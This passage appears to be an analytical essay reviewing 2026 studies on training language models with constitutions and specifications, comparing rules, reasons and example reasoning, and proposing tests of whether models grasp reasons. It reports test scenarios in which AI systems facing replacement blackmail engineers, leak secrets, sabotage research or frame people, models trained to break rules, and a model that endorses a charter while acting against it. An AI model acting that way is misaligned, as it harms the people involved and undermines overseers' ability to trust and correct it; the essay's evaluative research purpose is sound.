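According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), existing models write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts, short stories and other documents that discuss the constitution or show AI systems acting on it. The new model learns from these documents as it learned from ordinary text. To produce the example conversations, Claude drafts a reply to a difficult question, then rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The developer leaves the constitution out when training the new model on these conversations, so the model learns to reply as if it could see the document. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own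 answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Another model can score each answer by checking it against the specification.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, and Anthropic's constitution more on explaining values and asking for judgment, although each contains some of both. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning behind each approach. A model that knows why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't mention. But values may be too vague to constrain a model, in which case more detailed rules would work better. Li and Wichers, who were on an Anthropic fellowship programme, note that the debate has been mostly philosophical. They and their supervisors at the company ran experiments on the question.

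### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications for a model that prefers cheeses like cream cheese to cheeses like Brie. One said the model has this preference because it values things people can afford, and the other said it's because the model values American things. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about each specification. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant says things like "I prefer cream cheese over Brie".

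Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations fitted both values, just as Jones's past answers fitted both plus and quus, so the difference had to come from the documents. Copies given the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

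Colin's training left a similar gap, since unwashed hands were always both unpopular and dangerous to patients. The cheese experiment suggests that a developer can fill such a gap by stating a reason, but it doesn't show that either copy saw any merit in the reason. Each adopted the value the researchers had written down, and might have adopted a less sensible one just as readily.

An outside group has repeated the experiment on models from six families. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked whether the documents made more difference to a model that also had the conversations about cheese. If T measures how strongly a model shows a value, they calculated:

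(T with both − T with cheese only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

A positive result means that the documents and the conversations together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve results, one for each value in each model, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could easily have been due to chance. Llama showed the effect for American values (0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04). Baines and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they describe the effects as small and inconsistent.

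A result near zero counts against the idea that the model used the stated reason to interpret the examples. The documents might still have shifted the model's preferences equally, with or without the cheese.

### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues also wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one broke each rule into many subrules. The two longer specifications were the same length. The researchers trained two Qwen models on equal amounts of text for each specification, then tested them in stories about an AI system that handles a company's email. The system discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger.

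Adding either reasons or subrules reduced misconduct and what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm. A nurse would misuse policy if she cited a rule against leaving patients alone to justify not fetching a doctor for a patient who had collapsed.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
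| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Knowing the reason for a rule could help prevent its misuse. If the nurse knows that the rule exists because patients can get worse while nobody is watching, she can't honestly use it to keep the doctor away. A subrule about fetching help would stop her too, but she would need another one for fires. The two longer specifications were the same length, so the reasons did not do better just by adding more words. On Qwen3, though, little misuse was left for either reasons or subrules to remove.

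Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less difference when they varied the reasons for a set of rules. Roger works at Anthropic, so the study isn't a fully independent check. The researchers trained an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on three constitutions that shared five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, and another said they bind the model "because this constitution assigns them", which is the sort of reason Colin would give. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to support America. It said the model doesn't help anyone cause serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

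When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. The researchers then rewarded all three models when they broke the rules, for example by answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The three ended up giving harmful answers at similar rates, and they argued at similar rates that the rule against harm didn't apply.

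So the models had learned different explanations without behaving very differently. But the third constitution gave a poor reason for not harming people, because it doesn't apply when the harm stays secret. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution and, unlike Li and colleagues in their comparison, rewarded the models for misbehaving. Reasons might help a model interpret its rules but give it little protection against training that rewards breaking them.

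### Examples that include the reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in stories like the one about the email system. In their versions, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did such things 22 per cent of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the assistant refrained, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

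Next, they produced new examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it now discussed its values and ethical obligations more often. Training on the best set of these examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The researchers repeated some comparisons with sets of equal size and got similar results.

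Since the assistant resisted temptation in both sets, the improvement probably came from what it wrote before deciding. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than examples alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

However, "reasoning" here can include citing rules. In one reply from the best set, the assistant declines to falsify performance data, saying that it opposes deception, that it must work within established rules, and that such tampering is grounds for termination according to a company email. Colin could have given the same reasons. The replies in that set were produced under instructions to respect society's rules and norms and to let humans make the final decision. So the drop to 3 per cent may partly reflect a stronger habit of citing rules.

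In another set of examples, which resemble Ruth's reasoning more closely, a user faces a dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid, where staff must approve any defensive measure that affects more than 10 per cent of the network. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, and he wants to raise the limit. He mentions that the rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant replies that it would want to understand why that happened before raising any limit. It treats the rule as having a purpose that any new limit would also have to serve.

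These conversations worked as well as the best set of stories and used about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the assistant in them only gave advice and never faced temptation itself. A model trained on them declined to blackmail an engineer over an affair, and objected that this would violate his privacy and manipulate him through threats.

The rate of misconduct rose from 1 per cent to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better. But rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

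### Reciting a constitution and believing it

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They compared models trained on different collections of documents, testing each model's factual knowledge of the constitution, its answers to open-ended questions about its values, and its behaviour in the blackmail story. Models that knew the constitution better tended to do better on the other two tests, and the researchers concluded that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content". The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent with training on a large collection that included many stories about admirable AI systems.

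This is some evidence against mere recitation, but more documents could have improved each score separately. A student who spends longer on the ward will get better at reciting the poster and at washing his hands, whether or not he connects the two. The abilities can also develop at different times. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits, early versions could list the traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation.

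Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The difference remained when they added high-quality example conversations, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released publicly. They take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character.

A model that describes Claude's values without claiming them resembles Raz's guest, who can tell his vegetarian friend what she shouldn't eat without accepting her norm. But the model may describe them this way only because it is unsure whether "you" refers to Claude. If it did claim the values, this would at most suggest that it had accepted the constitution's norms as its own. It could still fail to grasp why they are justified, just as Colin accepts the ward's norms completely but can't say what is wrong with unwashed hands.

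### Whether the results hold up elsewhere

Anthropic's staff or researchers they supervised produced most of these results, which rest on a small number of invented stories. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their models might still cause harm in situations their tests don't cover.

Other developers have had mixed results with similar methods. The team at Google DeepMind found that example conversations improved its model on all four safety tests and that documents helped on most of them. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on documents about systems that behave badly. After both models were trained in mathematics and coding, the difference between them mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. But the documents described fictional AI systems and didn't explain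 a specification, so the result doesn't directly contradict the Anthropic studies. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to teach a model compassion for animals, but the benefit disappeared after they trained it on 5,000 unrelated examples.

The closest thing to an outside replication comes from Baines and colleagues, who also repeated one of the safety experiments by Li and colleagues. In the original, one Qwen model misbehaved in 68 per cent of the email stories. Training it on example conversations that included reasoning reduced this to 48 per cent, and adding documents about a specification reduced it to 5 per cent. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort a system's judgment. This result held up well when Baines and colleagues trained the model again, as they got 44 per cent without the documents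 and 6 per cent with them.

They then replaced 2 per cent of the good examples with bad ones. Misconduct rose to 31 per cent in the model that had the documents and to 65 per cent in the one that didn't. With 20 per cent bad examples, the documents no longer kept misconduct below its original level. A second Qwen model was less sensitive.

Baines and colleagues saw a sharper reversal in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which gives priority to crews that have had less work, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. But if 164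 of the training examples had favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

Colin has never been this inconsistent. He does what he says people should do, whereas this model recommended one standard and acted on another.

The reversal is less surprising than the numbers make it look, because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives and every example that distinguished between them pointed to profit. If Jones's teacher had marked 5 as the right answer to 68 + 57, and done the same for 163 other large sums, he would have been sensible to conclude that she wanted quus. The documents also said that a clerk's ultimate aim was to apply the charter exactly, and did little to explain why crews with less work should come first. The experiment therefore shows how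 easily training can override a stated motive, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a model has learned a good justification.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that were in the documents but never demonstrated in the examples. Their largest model followed these rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the documents. The gain shrank, but apparently did not disappear, when they replaced the documents that showed clerks applying those rules with documents that only described them.

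### Responding to reasons or conforming to them

These findings could mean that models have begun to respond to reasons. The advice conversations support this reading. Training on advice to users, such as one asking about a power grid, changed what the model did when it could gain by blackmailing an engineer, even though the two situations have little in common on the surface.

The other reading is that the reasons are just more text for the model to conform to. A model trained on documents about an assistant that values affordability behaves as that assistant would, and documents about why blackmail is wrong add detail to the character it imitates. This reading would explain why the cheese experiment worked with two unrelated values.

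Even on the second reading, a model has to work out what threatens privacy in order to respond as someone who cares about privacy would in a case that no document mentions. Ruth does this too, and she got her reasons from teachers and textbooks. But if a textbook gave her a false reason for a rule, or one that didn't apply to her patient, she could notice and change her verdict, whereas a model that only conformed would keep the verdict it had learned. Three of the tests proposed earlier for Ruth and Colin could be adapted to look for this difference.

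A tester could start by changing the cheese experiment so that the stated reason no longer supports the trained preference. Suppose a shop sells Brie for less than cream cheese. If affordability explains the first model's preference, the model should now recommend the Brie. If it has learned separate preferences for certain cheeses and for cheap things, it may still recommend the cream cheese. This test is only a proposal. Li and colleagues tested whether the stated value extended to new items, which is easier than overturning a preference learned directly from the training examples.

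A team at Google DeepMind accidentally trained a model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The model's training examples showed the assistant asking for clarification when a question was unclear, and each example was reasonable. The team built a tool to find such patterns in its training data. The fault was in one early version and doesn't show that models in general fail to grasp the purpose of what they learn.

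Baines and colleagues varied the extra cost of the crew that the charter favoured. The model trained only on examples that fitted both motives kept choosing that crew as the cost rose. The model that had seen the 164 profitable choices stopped choosing it much more often. This test shows which motive controlled each model's choices. A test of whether a model understood the charter would have to change something that bears on the charter's purpose. For example, the crew with the least work might have asked for time off.

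Another proposal is to train a model on a standard whose stated rationale is false. A specification could tell it to give distances in miles when writing for readers in France, and give as the reason that the French measure their roads in miles. The model will already have learned from other text that they use kilometres. A second specification could give the same instruction for American readers, with a true reason. If the model defends both rules equally well, it is probably repeating what its developer wrote. If it points out the mistake in the first, it has at least compared the reason with the facts. It might still write in miles while thinking the rule pointless, so the tester should watch which unit it uses and also ask it whether using kilometres would be wrong.

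The constitution that Khursheed and colleagues based on American interests would allow a similar test. A tester could ask the model whether it would be all right to help with a serious harm that would benefit America and that nobody would ever discover. The constitution's stated reason for refusing would not count against helping in that case. If the model still objected because of what would happen to the victim, it would be relying on a reason that the constitution didn't give. But it might have learned that reason from OpenAI's original training, so its answer wouldn't show that it had worked the reason out for itself.

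The remaining proposal is to ask a model Turiel's question, whether an act would still be wrong if the model's developer permitted it. As with hands and badges, the tester should also ask about a rule that the developer can change, such as keeping answers short. A model that judged helping a stalker to be right if the developer permitted it would be treating both rules as Colin treats the rules on his ward.

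Khursheed and colleagues' comparison comes closest to this test, because one of their models learned that its rules bind it only because the constitution assigns them. But the constitution stayed in force throughout. Ruth and Colin also behave alike until the hospital withdraws a rule, so we can't infer from the three models' similar conduct how they would act if permitted to break the rules. The next step would be to tell each model that its developer had cancelled the constitution and see which rules it kept.

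Users often claim permission that they don't have, so a model may refuse because it doesn't believe them. A tester can reduce this risk by asking the model to suppose that the permission is real. Developers can also train a model to say that cruelty would be wrong even with their permission, so an invented norm would again make a better test. Even then, a model might judge an act permissible and decline to do it, or judge it wrong and do it because its specification tells it to defer to its developer. The tester should therefore ask separately whether the act would be wrong and whether the model would do it.
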